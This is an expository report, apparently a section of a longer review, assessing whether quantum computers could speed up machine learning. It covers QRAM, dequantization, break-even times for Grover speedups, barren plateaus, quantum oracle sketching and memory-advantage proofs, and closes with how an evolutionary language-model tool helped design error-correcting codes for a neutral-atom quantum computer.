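Their main open question now has a theoretical answer. *Scalable Passive QRAM* (Jain, Dalzell and Hann, 2026), published in October from Amazon's quantum computing centre, gives a blueprint. The user sets the address qubits and excites one "start" qubit. Interactions built permanently into the chip then carry the excitation through the tree, and the answer is ready after a known time. The energy per request grows with log N and the time with (log N)². Jaques and Rattew had shown that the mathematical size of the interactions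 in such a device must grow with N. Jain and colleagues accept this, but their device uses little energy because only a few excitations ever move through it. An error in one branch of the tree hardly affects the others, so the parts need only moderate precision.

Nobody has built this memory. The bucket-brigade memories built so far hold four and eight bits. Jain and colleagues calculate that one of the largest silicon wafers in industrial use could hold about 500 megabytes, with an error below 10% per request at 0.014 degrees above absolute zero. The 15 trillion tokens used to train one of Meta's Llama models would fill about 30 terabytes at two bytes each, or 60,000 such wafers. To build one, engineers would still need to find a layout, connect distant qubits and make groups of four qubits interact in the right way.

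Using the noisy memory within an error-corrected computation would also require classical computers to do an amount of work proportional to N, so Jain and colleagues say they have not fully justified the assumption that QRAM needs few resources. *From Bits to Qubits* (2026) classifies such a memory as "quantum-passive classical-active". It suggests that one of the most feasible routes to a general advantage is a memory that does need more resources as N grows, but with overheads so small that users hardly notice.

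A programmer can do without QRAM by building the data into the quantum circuit, which takes about N gates for N data values. This works well for code-breaking and chemistry because their inputs are small. A number used in RSA encryption fits on a sheet of paper, and a standard problem in quantum chemistry has about 180,000 coefficients. For large tables without helpful structure, loading the data can take up most of the computation, according to the review *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026). Recent proposals for AI often still assume QRAM, including the method for running neural networks in *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (2025). *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) instead proposes quantum oracle sketching, a technique that it claims avoids the data-loading problem.

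### Classical algorithms that catch up

Even quantum memory that added no overhead would not guarantee an advantage, because a classical computer with equally convenient access to the data may do nearly as well. Aaronson gave an early example involving a 2013 quantum algorithm that decides which of two clusters a new data point belongs to. The algorithm takes about log(mn)/ε steps for m points with n coordinates each. The simplest way to load its data requires the coordinates to be roughly similar in size. In that case, a classical computer can pick coordinates at random and estimate the answer in about log(mn)/ε² steps, so the supposedly exponential speedup is at most quadratic.

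In her work on recommendations, Ewin Tang turned this kind of observation into a general method called dequantization. A shop might have a table of customers and products in which each entry records how much a customer likes a product. If people's tastes follow a few patterns, the table is approximately "low-rank", meaning that every row is approximately a mixture of k typical rows, where k is much smaller than the number of customers or products. A quantum algorithm could use this structure to pick a good recommendation exponentially faster than the classical methods known at the time.

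Tang's *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* explains why the comparison was unfair. The quantum algorithm started with data already prepared as quantum states, while its classical competitors got only a plain table. Tang gave the classical computer comparable help. Besides looking up entries of a list x, it can pick position i at random with probability xᵢ²/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes proportional to x picks positions with the same probabilities.

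A simple data structure makes such picks fast. Suppose x is (1, 2, 2, 4). The computer stores the squares (1, 4, 4 and 16), the sums of the left and right pairs (5 and 20) and the total (25). To pick a position, it chooses the left pair with probability 5/25 or the right pair with probability 20/25, then chooses within that pair in the same way. It picks the last position with probability 20/25 × 16/20 = 16/25, as required. For a list of a billion numbers, this takes about 30 choices.

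With such picks, the computer can estimate the inner product of two lists, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …, without reading either in full. It picks a position i from x, calculates yᵢ‖x‖²/xᵢ, and averages the results of many picks. If y is (2, 1, 0, 1), the four possible results are 50, 12.5, 0 and 6.25. Weighted by their probabilities, they average 8, the correct inner product. The number of picks needed to keep the error within a given fraction of ‖x‖‖y‖ is the same whether the lists have four entries or four billion.

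Tang's recommendation algorithm applies this idea to the whole table. It samples rows and columns, favouring those with large entries, and uses ordinary methods to find the main patterns of taste in the resulting small table. It then uses inner products to estimate how a particular customer combines these patterns, and picks a product at random from the combination. The number of entries it reads depends on k and the accuracy required, not on the number of customers or products. The algorithm was exponentially faster than earlier classical ones, which removed the quantum algorithm's exponential advantage. Similar methods can find the main directions of variation in data, cluster data and solve low-rank systems of equations.

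Tang's rule of thumb is that dequantization probably works for linear algebra in which only a few dimensions matter. It does not work in general for HHL's sparse matrices, which can have high rank. It also fails when the answer depends on every entry at once. One example is sampling from the Fourier transform of a list, which describes the list as a sum of waves. Each wave depends on the whole list, so a few entries reveal little about it, but a quantum computer can carry out the transform easily. Tang also warns that the classical algorithms have larger errors than standard techniques, and that their running times rise steeply with k and the required accuracy. They may never be useful in practice, and a quantum computer might still be faster by a large polynomial factor. However, Tang notes that the low-dimensional problems they solve were also the most practical ones in quantum machine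 learning.

### When a quadratic speedup pays

Many of the remaining proposals offer a polynomial speedup, often a quadratic one from Grover's algorithm for searching an unsorted list. Whether this is worth having depends on how long each step takes. Suppose a classical computer needs N steps of length t_c and a quantum computer needs √N steps of length t_q. They finish at the same time when N·t_c = √N·t_q, so √N = t_q/t_c. The running time at that point is √N·t_q, or

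t_q²/t_c

The classical computer is faster on any shorter job. Suppose a quantum step takes a millisecond, which is plausible if each step contains many error-corrected operations. Suppose also that a classical step takes a nanosecond and the work runs on 10,000 processors in parallel, for an effective t_c of 10⁻¹³ seconds. The break-even time is then 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. To be ten times faster, the quantum computer would need a problem that takes it about three years to solve.

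The result depends strongly on the type of speedup. If a job that takes N classical steps of length t_c takes N^(1/p) quantum steps of length t_q, the break-even time is t_q·(t_q/t_c)^(1/(p−1)). The table applies this formula to one classical computer and two values of t_q.

| Speedup | Quantum steps | Break-even time if t_q is 1 ms | Break-even time if t_q is 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | N^(2/3) | 3 billion years | 3 million years |
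| Quadratic (p = 2) | N^(1/2) | 4 months | 28 hours |
| Cubic (p = 3) | N^(1/3) | 100 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Quartic (p = 4) | N^(1/4) | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

A cubic speedup would therefore be useful on almost any large job. The first row roughly describes multiplying two large matrices, the main calculation in modern neural networks. For matrices with n rows and columns, the simplest classical method takes n³ steps and a quantum method takes about n². The quantum method breaks even only when n reaches ten billion with the slower step, or one billion with the faster one. The largest Llama 3 model has a dimension of about 16,000.

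Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, made a similar calculation with less favourable numbers. They estimated that quantum computers have a disadvantage of about 10¹³ per operation. Slower gates contribute a factor of 1,000 and error correction a factor of 100. The remaining factor of 100 million arises because graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, can run far more operations in parallel for the same money. A quadratic speedup then breaks even at 10²⁶ classical operations. At an assumed 100 microseconds each, the corresponding 10¹³ quantum operations would take about 32 years.

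Gundlach and colleagues also looked for AI tasks that might be large enough. One candidate is hyperparameter search, in which developers train a model many times with different settings and keep the best result. The largest search the researchers knew of involved several hundred training runs, but Grover's algorithm would need about 10²⁴ possibilities to offer an advantage, even with some progress in hardware. The algorithm also fails easily if the same settings give a different score each time, as they often do when training involves chance. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, there would have to be more than 10²⁰ possible actions to choose from for a quantum advantage.

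These estimates extrapolate from superconducting machines. The break-even time for a quadratic speedup depends on the square of t_q, so a much faster type of quantum computer, perhaps one based on light, would change the estimates considerably, and slow hardware is at a great disadvantage. If a step took 10 milliseconds on a trapped-ion machine, the four months in the example would become 32 years. Better error correction mainly reduces the number of physical qubits needed and allows longer computations, but it doesn't necessarily make each step faster. Classical chips are also improving. Gundlach and colleagues think this progress could stall in the 2030s, which could make quantum computers more competitive, but without a breakthrough they expect no meaningful effect on deep learning in the next decade or two.

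### Quantum neural networks and barren plateaus

Another approach is to replace the neural network with a quantum circuit that has adjustable angles instead of weights. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times on each example, and a classical computer uses the measurements to estimate the error and adjust the angles. This does not require QRAM if the examples are small, and early versions can run on noisy machines. But nobody has proved that such circuits generally learn faster than classical networks.

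Training requires the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each angle. For many circuits, the classical computer can find this for each angle in turn by running the circuit with that angle shifted up and then down by a quarter turn, and halving the difference between the two errors. Because measurement results are random, this is always an estimate, and halving its uncertainty takes four times as many runs.

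On a "barren plateau", the gradient is too small to detect. A random circuit on n qubits spreads its state over a space with 2ⁿ dimensions, so changing one angle barely changes the output. If the variance of the gradient is 2⁻ⁿ, a typical gradient is about 2^(−n/2), and detecting it takes about 2ⁿ runs. At a million runs a second, estimating the effect of a single angle takes a second with 20 qubits, 13 days with 40 and 36,000 years with 60.

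Classical networks can have vanishing gradients too, but *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to different causes. In a classical network, the gradient is a product of factors from successive layers, so it shrinks if many of them are small. Engineers largely solved this with careful starting weights and connections that skip layers. In a quantum circuit, the gradient shrinks as the number of qubits grows, which is a serious problem because the method's promise lies in using more qubits.

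Researchers have proposed dozens of remedies. Aghaei Saem, Tafreshi and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls when tackling the exponential concentration of parameterized quantum models*, argue that several popular ones do not work. Developers often test a remedy by checking whether the gradient has become larger, but multiplying the error by a huge number also makes the gradient larger, and it enlarges the noise just as much. They therefore look at the probabilities of the measurement results. If these are almost the same for all settings of the angles, a realistic number of runs cannot distinguish one setting from another, and no later processing can recover the missing information. Ordinary training on a plateau is then a random walk. Their argument covers a method that adapts to the geometry of quantum states, one that uses only the best measurement results, and one in which a classical network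 chooses the starting angles. They add that these methods may help training in other ways.

A barren plateau may not cover all of a circuit's parameter settings, so training might succeed from an unusually good starting point. Designers can also restrict the circuit to keep the gradient large. But Marco Cerezo and others argued in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that classical computers can usually simulate circuits that are provably free of barren plateaus. If they are right, circuits restricted in this way usually don't need a quantum computer.

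The two properties might go together because restrictions that keep a circuit from spreading through the whole space also leave a classical computer with less to track. *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases. If the circuit has few layers and its qubits interact only with their neighbours in a line, entanglement stays limited and a classical computer can store the state compactly. Other circuits consist almost entirely of Clifford gates, which classical computers simulate easily. Each additional gate of another kind multiplies the computation required by up to four, so a classical computer can handle ten such gates but not 40. A classical computer can also simulate a circuit whose gates together generate only a small family of transformations.

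Sometimes a classical computer can replace a circuit without simulating it. Masot-Llima and colleagues distinguish between evaluating the function a circuit computes and identifying that function from the circuit's angles. The function may have a short classical formula even when finding that formula from the angles is intractable. Developers may then be able to train a classical "surrogate" model that can represent every function the circuit could produce. This doesn't always work, and some circuits probably have no efficient classical formula. A quantum advantage is still possible, but the circuit has to be both trainable and hard to replace, and the problem has to be one where such a circuit helps.

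### Tests against classical models

Chang and Cerezo point out that classical neural networks routinely do better than theory predicts, so theory may also be too pessimistic about quantum ones. The obvious way to find out is to compare quantum and classical networks directly.

A fair test compares the quantum model with the best efficient classical model for the same task, since beating a weak one is little evidence of a useful advantage. According to Gundlach and colleagues, *Better than classical?*, a 2024 study by Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld, found little or no advantage for trainable quantum circuits under proper benchmarking. The study is now two years old and could not settle how well much larger models would perform.

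A general weakness of such comparisons is that the models are small. Sun and colleagues note that researchers simulate most quantum neural networks on classical computers, which run out of memory after a few dozen qubits if they store every amplitude. The tests therefore cover only models small enough for a classical computer to do everything the quantum model does. They can show that a quantum circuit describes some pattern in data well, perhaps with fewer adjustable numbers than a classical network needs, but not that quantum hardware would save time. Showing that would require measuring the total time, including the time to convert the data into quantum form and the results back. As of May 2026, Sun and colleagues knew of no quantum computer that met the conditions for a practical advantage.

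This puts quantum machine learning at an unfair disadvantage in one respect, because classical machine learning advanced largely by trial and error on ever larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reliable quantum hardware would allow the same experimentation and might lead to better algorithms. But barren plateaus would become more severe at the sizes the new hardware made possible.

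## What has been proved and tested about quantum advantage in learning

Researchers have proved that quantum computers can learn some things with far less time, data or memory than classical ones. The early proofs used artificial puzzles or data that was already quantum. In April 2026 a team extended them to ordinary data such as film reviews, which matters more for AI.

### Problems built to be hard for classical computers

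The best-known puzzle, from Liu, Arunachalam and Temme's *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning* (2021), uses discrete logarithms. Dividing successive powers of 2 by the prime number 11, starting from 2⁰, leaves remainders of 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. The discrete logarithm of 9 is 6, because 2⁶ leaves a remainder of 9. For very large primes, nobody knows a fast classical way to find these exponents, and some common encryption depends on that difficulty. Shor's method finds them quickly on a quantum computer.

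The puzzle gives a positive label to the half of the numbers whose exponents fall in one unbroken range. If the range is 1 to 5, the positive numbers are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10. The labels for 1 to 10 are then − + − + + − − + − +, which looks random, but sorting the numbers by exponent puts the positive ones in a single block. The learner sees labelled examples and has to classify new numbers. A quantum computer can in effect sort the numbers by exponent, and then it only has to find where the block begins. If discrete logarithms are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient classical learner can do noticeably better than guessing.

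The exponential speedup here is in time and comes from Shor's method; the learning itself is easy. Data with hidden discrete logarithms rarely occur outside cryptography, and *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* counts this result among several speedups that rely on "highly contrived problems". It puts a 2025 proposal for quantum generative models in the same group, while Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, cite that proposal as a proven and experimentally demonstrated advantage. Both descriptions can be right, because an advantage can be proven and demonstrated on a contrived problem. These results show that no general law prevents quantum computers from learning faster from classical data, so the remaining question is whether useful data have the necessary structure.

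### Data that are already quantum

The data-loading problem disappears if the data arrive as quantum states, for instance from a physics experiment. Experimenters normally measure each state as it arrives and analyse the results on a classical computer. They could instead keep the states in a quantum computer and process them before measuring.

Hsin-Yuan Huang and others proved in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments*, published in *Science* in 2022, that the second approach can require exponentially fewer experiments. One of their methods measures two copies of a state together. Measuring one property of a qubit can disturb another, but comparing each property across two copies doesn't disturb the other comparisons, so a single joint measurement gives some information about every property. The team tested the idea using up to 40 qubits and 1,300 gates on a Google processor and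 found a substantial advantage despite the noise.

Quantum advantage in learning reduces the number of experiments needed. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no amount of classical computing can make up for this advantage, because the missing information was never recorded. They add that many such advantages concern theoretical constructs.

Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, asked whether an advantage of this kind would survive on today's hardware. In their task, each state of n qubits hides a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string y of n bits. The function determines the signs of the amplitudes:

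|ψ⟩ = 2^(−n/2) Σ (−1)^f(y) |y⟩

A secret string α pairs each y with a partner, formed by flipping the bits of y wherever α has a 1. The learner has to name any one y and say whether f has the same value for y and its partner.

The fully quantum learner works out α from training examples, then runs a short circuit that combines the amplitudes of each y and its partner on the last qubit. Matching signs reinforce the result 0, and opposite signs reinforce the result 1. Without noise, one copy of the state is enough for a correct answer. A "measure-first" learner must choose its measurements before it gets any labels, so it cannot tailor them to α. With 40 qubits, each α creates about 550 billion pairs, and generic measurements reveal very little about any one pair.

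Noise lowers the quantum learner's accuracy to (1 + V)/2, where V is roughly the product of three factors between 0 and 1, for noise in the incoming state, the circuit and the final readout. Suppose 20 of 40 qubits take part in the circuit. If the incoming states undergo thermal relaxation (a loss of energy) of strength 0.1, the paper's formula gives a first factor of 0.9¹⁰ × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.125. The learner would be right only 56% of the time, even with a perfect circuit and readout. At a strength of 0.01, it would be right about 91% of the time.

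Danaci and colleagues modelled three devices. One could connect any two qubits directly but had an error rate of 1% per two-qubit gate. The other two could connect only neighbouring qubits and had error rates of 0.1% and 1%. The measure-first learners had unlimited classical computing but could measure only one copy of the state at a time. At 30 to 40 qubits, they would need months or years of measurements to match the noisy quantum learner, assuming a million experiments a second, which would use about 30 trillion copies a year.

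This is evidence that an experiment is feasible, but nobody has yet run the task at that size. The team simulated the measurement circuit on up to 22 qubits and extrapolated. They call the problem contrived and note that quantum data are generally hard to get out of the device that produces them.

These advantages could eventually be useful in physics and chemistry. They don't help with text or photographs, which contain no quantum states for a quantum computer to process.

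### How quantum oracle sketching works

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, by Haimeng Zhao and others at Caltech, Google and elsewhere, is the strongest result so far for ordinary data. Many quantum algorithms access their data through an oracle, an operation that can look up many entries in superposition. The paper's method, quantum oracle sketching, builds an approximate oracle from a stream of random examples, so it doesn't need QRAM or any other store of the full dataset.

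In the simplest case, the data consist of N addresses with one bit f(x) at each address x. A query should reverse the sign of the amplitude of every address whose bit is 1 and leave the others alone. Reversing a sign is the same as turning the amplitude's phase, which is an angle, by 180 degrees. The computer does this gradually:

1. A random example arrives, consisting of an address x and its bit f(x).
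2. If the bit is 1, the computer turns the phase of that address by 180 × N/M degrees, where M is the number of examples it plans to use.
3. It discards the example and waits for the next one.
4. After M examples, each address has come up about M/N times, so the addresses whose bit is 1 have turned by about 180 degrees in total.

With four addresses and 400 examples, each step is 1.8 degrees and each address comes up about 100 times. An address that happens to come up 110 times turns 198 degrees, 18 degrees too far.

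The number of times an address comes up typically varies by about √(M/N), so its final angle is off by an amount proportional to √(N/M). Overshoots and undershoots largely cancel when averaged over many possible streams, leaving an error proportional to the square of the typical deviation, or N/M. Keeping the error below ε therefore takes about N/ε examples. More general random rotations would have an error of about N²/M and would need so many examples that no advantage would remain. The sketch avoids this because each rotation affects only one address, so errors at different addresses do not compound.

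A useful algorithm makes several queries and needs a new sketch for each. With Q queries, each one can contribute an error of only ε/Q, so it needs NQ/ε examples. The total is

M ≈ NQ²/ε

Zhao's team proved that no method of turning random examples into queries can improve on this scaling in general. They also extended the technique to lists and sparse matrices, which lets a quantum computer run algorithms derived from HHL on streamed data. The computer repeats the process, measures the solution in many different ways, and uses the measurements to build a small classical model that can classify any number of new examples.

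The method therefore avoids storing the data but must read them. The data matrix must also still be sparse and well-conditioned.

### A saving in memory

The classical side of the proof is about what a machine can remember. Suppose each useful piece of information is spread over blocks of N noisy examples, so that a machine has to combine something from one block with something from the next. A classical machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from block to block. After M examples it has crossed about M/N boundaries and carried at most S × M/N bits. If the problem requires Q_C bits of information about the data, then, leaving out constants,

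M × S ≥ N × Q_C

For some problems, Q_C is nearly as large as N, while a quantum algorithm needs only a few queries. Zhao's team showed that such problems can be expressed as classification, as finding the main direction of variation in data, or as solving linear equations. For classification with D features, a quantum computer needs a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D, while a classical machine that sees the same number of examples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to D. Extra computing time does not help the classical machine, because it has already discarded the examples. Unlike the discrete-logarithm result, this proof does not assume that any problem is hard for classical computers.

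The inequality also leaves open the possibility that, if the data stay the same, a classical machine with a thousandth of the memory could succeed with a thousand times as many examples. The team proved a much larger gap in the number of examples needed only for data that keep changing while the underlying rule stays roughly fixed, as when film reviewers adopt new slang but still like and dislike the same things. A classical machine with too little memory then needs superpolynomially more examples, meaning more than any fixed power of N. For unchanging data, the paper offers evidence of a similar gap in running time but no proof.

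Reading the data can still take a very long time. The following table illustrates this, ignoring constants. It assumes 10 queries, an error of 0.1, and examples processed in sequence at one per microsecond.

| Number of data values (N) | Qubits to hold an address | Examples needed | Quantum running time | Classical storage at 4 bytes per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 20 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes | 4 megabytes |
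| 10⁹ | 30 | 10¹² | 12 days | 4 gigabytes |
| 10¹² | 40 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years | 4 terabytes |

In the last row, the quantum computer takes 32 years and saves 4 terabytes of storage, which would fit on an ordinary hard disk. The guaranteed saving is smaller. If Q_C equals N, the inequality implies that a classical machine seeing the same 10¹⁵ examples needs at least 10⁹ bits of memory, or 125 megabytes. The best practical classical method may need much more, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

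Zhao and his co-authors acknowledge that a classical machine with memory proportional to N has a comparable running time in theory, and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. But they note that most of the small rotations can be done in any order, so a quantum computer might perform many of them in parallel. To reduce 32 years to a week, it would have to process about 1,700 examples at once, which would probably require many more qubits and reduce the saving in memory. They also note that if the data arrive slowly, both machines spend most of their time waiting.

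Error rates may be a bigger obstacle than the number of logical qubits. IBM's July announcement already involved 70 logical qubits, more than the team's examples require. But a computation with 10¹⁵ rotations works reliably only if each rotation fails less than about once in 10¹⁶ attempts, and even the best logical qubit on Helios is far less reliable than that.

### The film reviews and the RNA data

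Zhao's team estimated the memory saving on real datasets, including film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and gene-activity measurements from single blood cells. One task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each review becomes a list of numbers, one for each word, and a support vector machine learns a weight for each word. To classify a review, it multiplies each number by its word's weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is positive. The team also tested how well each method could find a dataset's first principal component, the direction in which the examples vary most.

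For classification, the number of logical qubits comes from a formula. Apart from a single classical number, the memory required is

2⌈log₂(N + 2D)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 3

Here N is the number of reviews, D is the number of words, s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With invented but plausible figures of 50,000 reviews, 100,000 words and no word in more than 30,000 reviews, this comes to 54 qubits. Doubling all three figures adds only three qubits.

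The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits on the team's datasets. This was about a million times less memory than classical methods that store the whole dataset used, and about ten thousand times less than the classical streaming methods the team tested.

The comparison counts one logical qubit as one stored number. At four bytes per number, ten thousand times 60 numbers take up 2.4 megabytes, and a million times 60 take up 240 megabytes. Any phone has that much memory, whereas 60 logical qubits may require thousands of physical qubits and a room full of equipment. The experiments therefore provide evidence of how memory needs grow, but not of a dataset too large for existing computers.

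The team solved the problem classically to find the accuracy, relying on their proof that the quantum method eventually reaches the same answer as the standard one. They used the formula to find the number of qubits. They didn't use a quantum computer, and they didn't simulate the quantum circuits because circuits of that length on about 60 qubits are beyond classical simulation. Every method had as many examples and as much time as it needed, so the comparison doesn't measure speed.

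The classical methods used for comparison were general-purpose, and most saved memory by randomly merging words into fewer groups. Two adaptive methods that keep track of the most informative words improved accuracy by at most seven percentage points at intermediate memory sizes, and still needed far more memory to match the quantum method. The researchers left methods designed for a particular dataset to future work. Such methods might do considerably better, since the proof of classical hardness uses specially constructed data and doesn't show that film reviews are equally hard.

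The most quoted claim about this research is that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe. It appears in Zhao's Quantum Frontiers blog post, *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*. The arithmetic compares 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. But Zhao adds in the next sentence that the contrast would also require datasets and processing time on the scale of the universe.

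His more realistic example is a particle collider. The Large Hadron Collider produces petabytes of data an hour, and its operators keep perhaps one event in a hundred thousand. A small quantum computer could in principle learn from every event as it happened. The application is suitable because there is too much data to store and repeating the experiment is expensive. But the quantum computer would have to keep up with the data, and the physicists would have to know in advance what they wanted it to learn.

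### What later research adds

Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026), in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, point out that the classical lower bound in Zhao's paper assumes that examples arrive in blocks with a particular structure. They proved that an exponential saving in memory is also possible when the data arrive in completely random order, for a problem called Code Intersection. An error-correcting code is a set of permitted strings, and a random table marks each symbol at each position as acceptable or not. The task is to find a permitted string in which every symbol is acceptable at its position. A quantum computer needs memory that grows as a power of the string's length n, while a classical one needs memory exponential in some power of n.

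They also found a memory saving for the problem of fitting a polynomial to as many constraints as possible. The quantum memory grows as d log n and the classical memory in proportion to n, where d limits the polynomial's degree and n is the number of points, so the saving is large only when n is much larger than d. These results make quantum memory savings more credible in general, because they don't depend on the data arriving in a convenient order. But both problems are mathematical constructions, so the results don't show that classifying randomly ordered reviews is hard for a small classical machine.

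Whether quantum memory has a large advantage can depend on the order in which data arrives. *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) compares classical and quantum memory for data in random order and in an order chosen by an adversary. In one standard problem, a long list of bits arrives first, followed by questions about whether particular pairs of bits are equal. A classical machine has to remember about √n of the n bits, while a quantum computer needs only about log n qubits. If bits and questions arrive in random order, a classical machine can take an early question and wait for its two bits, so the exponential advantage disappears. Voronova also describes a problem about long cycles in a network for which quantum memory does not help in either order.

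She identifies another limitation, which she calls consumability. A computer can use a classical memory to answer any number of questions, but reading an answer from a quantum memory destroys the state. She proved that for a broad range of cases, answering m questions of this type from one stored quantum state takes a number of qubits proportional to m. A computer with a small quantum memory can answer many questions only if new data keep arriving, so that it can rebuild the state. Oracle sketching likewise needs fresh examples for every query. Zhao's team partly avoids this limitation by turning the result into a classical model, which can be used repeatedly.

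*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what the method would require of hardware. The qubits have to hold their state while the whole data stream arrives, and each new example has to influence a computation already running. Most quantum computers today instead accept a finished program, run it and return the results.

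Markidis therefore tested an offline version, in which a classical computer collects the examples and builds the circuit beforehand. This version gives up the proven memory advantage but allows study of the accuracy and the number of gates. The task was to match DNA sequences descended from the same parent, using 32 artificial sequences. In an ideal simulation with one query, 8,192 examples sampled from a dataset of 16,288 short segments gave 99% accuracy. With repeated queries, the error grew roughly as Q²/M, in agreement with the theory.

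For a smaller dataset that needed only nine qubits, the circuit used about a million two-qubit gates for 1,024 examples, or roughly a thousand per example. Combining the rotations that applied to the same address reduced the total to 398,000 for a single query, but only to 917,000 for eight queries. At current error rates, such a computation would fail long before it finished. Better ways of building the circuits could shorten them considerably, but at a thousand gates per example, the microsecond assumed in the table is very optimistic.

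*Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification* (2026) applies the memory estimate from Zhao's paper to a new dataset for detecting network attacks. It uses machine size as a stand-in for memory and does not measure running time, so it does not test whether the method is practical.

### What this means for training frontier models

These results give developers of frontier models no reason to train them on a quantum computer. Zhao writes on Quantum Frontiers that his team's findings "do not yet imply immediate utility" for generative AI such as large language models. The support vector machine he studied only adds up weighted features, and no theorem from this research covers a network with many layers and non-linear steps between them.

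Oracle sketching also doesn't reduce the arithmetic that accounts for most of the cost of training. It saves data storage, which is cheap even for Llama's 30 terabytes of training text. AI chips do run short of fast memory, but that's because they have to hold the weights and intermediate results of a huge network, and oracle sketching doesn't make the network smaller.

A more basic difficulty is that measuring n qubits yields only n bits. Zhao's method works because the user wants something compact, such as a rule for labelling reviews. But people use a language model partly for the enormous number of separate facts it has learned, and 60 qubits could not hold them.

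Frontier developers publish little about how they train their models, so some could have experimented with quantum hardware without announcing it. Google is perhaps the best placed to try, because it builds both frontier models and quantum computers. Yet Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, describe quantum machine learning as an emerging field in which a definitive advantage on real-world problems has been difficult to establish. They suggest concentrating on scientific problems with quantum data, partly to avoid the overhead of loading large classical datasets.

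The direct link from quantum computing to AI therefore seems very weak at present. In the toy model of linked growth, b is close to zero for quantum computers. This assessment would change if a quantum method trained a useful neural network in less total time, including the time to load the data, than the best classical method. It might also change if a theorem showed that oracle sketching works for deep networks with few queries, since the number of examples grows with the square of the number of queries, Q.

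Quantum computers could more plausibly help AI indirectly, by simulating molecules or materials to produce training data for classical models. Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that adding data from a quantum computer to a classical training set can let a classical model do things it could not otherwise do efficiently. This would mainly benefit models for chemistry and materials science, and would require quantum computers that can run much longer calculations than today's.

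## How AI is speeding up the design of quantum computers

The link from AI to quantum computing is stronger than the reverse. The main evidence is a March 2026 design for a code-breaking quantum computer, for which a language model helped find the error-correcting codes and the decoder. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* that about 10,000 physical qubits could run Shor's method against the encryption in wide use today, and about 26,000 could break a common elliptic-curve key in days. The design uses neutral atoms as qubits, which laser beams hold in place and can move. Most of the researchers work at Caltech or at Oratomic, a start-up that wants to build the machine.

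### Why denser codes need fewer qubits

The standard surface code stores one logical qubit in a square patch of physical qubits. A patch of distance d has d² data qubits and d² − 1 checks, each of which compares up to four neighbouring qubits. Each independent check removes one qubit's worth of freedom, which leaves d² − (d² − 1) = 1 logical qubit. At distance 24, that logical qubit needs 576 data qubits and nearly as many helper qubits.

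Cain and colleagues use high-rate codes, which store many logical qubits in one large block. Their largest block has 5,278 data qubits and 3,798 independent checks, which leaves 1,480 logical qubits. The checks protect all the logical qubits together, but each check compares ten qubits that may be far apart. Storing as many logical qubits in surface-code patches of distance 24 would take about 850,000 data qubits, or 160 times as many. Including helper qubits, the block needs about five atoms per logical qubit, which is the figure Caltech gives. Press reports of three or four probably leave out the helpers.

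These codes suit neutral atoms because a laser can move one atom across the array and place it next to another. Superconducting circuits are fixed in place and usually connect only to their neighbours.

Operating on a single logical qubit in such a tightly packed block is hard, so the proposed machine keeps most of its data in a dense memory and moves some logical qubits at a time into a smaller, less dense processor. In a version with 11,961 atoms, the memory takes up 5,913 and the processor 1,609. Another 2,565 prepare special states that some gates use up, and 1,874 help carry out operations within and between the blocks. A better memory code could therefore remove at most about half of the machine's atoms.

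### What the language model contributed

Robert Huang, one of the researchers, used OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that imitates natural selection. A language model proposes changes to a program. The tool runs and scores each new version, then keeps the best ones as starting points for the next round.

Code design suits this kind of search because a computer can test each candidate automatically. Qian Xu, another member of the team, had already identified a promising family of codes, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026). Within that family, 21 whole numbers between 0 and 90 define the largest memory code. There are about 10⁴¹ possible combinations, although many are equivalent, and small changes can make a large difference.

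The team described the process to *TIME* (Ostrovsky, 2026, *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*). Huang said the key algorithms were at first "about 1,000 times worse" and the design would not have worked. He did not expect OpenEvolve to find anything useful, but it tried thousands of ideas and combined earlier results in a new way. He thinks that without it the team would probably have tried a few ideas and given up. John Preskill, a co-author, said people still drove the research by asking the right questions and guiding the AI. The team then spent months checking what the AI had found.

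It isn't clear what Huang's factor of 1,000 measures. If it is a reduction in the logical error rate, it does not mean that AI reduced the number of qubits a thousandfold. On hardware whose error rate is a tenth of the threshold, a surface code could achieve the same reduction by increasing its distance from 24 to 30, which takes about 56% more qubits.

The checking also has limits. The largest code's distance is at most 24, but nobody has shown that it reaches 24. Its estimated failure rate, about 10⁻¹¹ per cycle, is extrapolated from simulations at higher error rates, because failures this rare are too hard to simulate directly.

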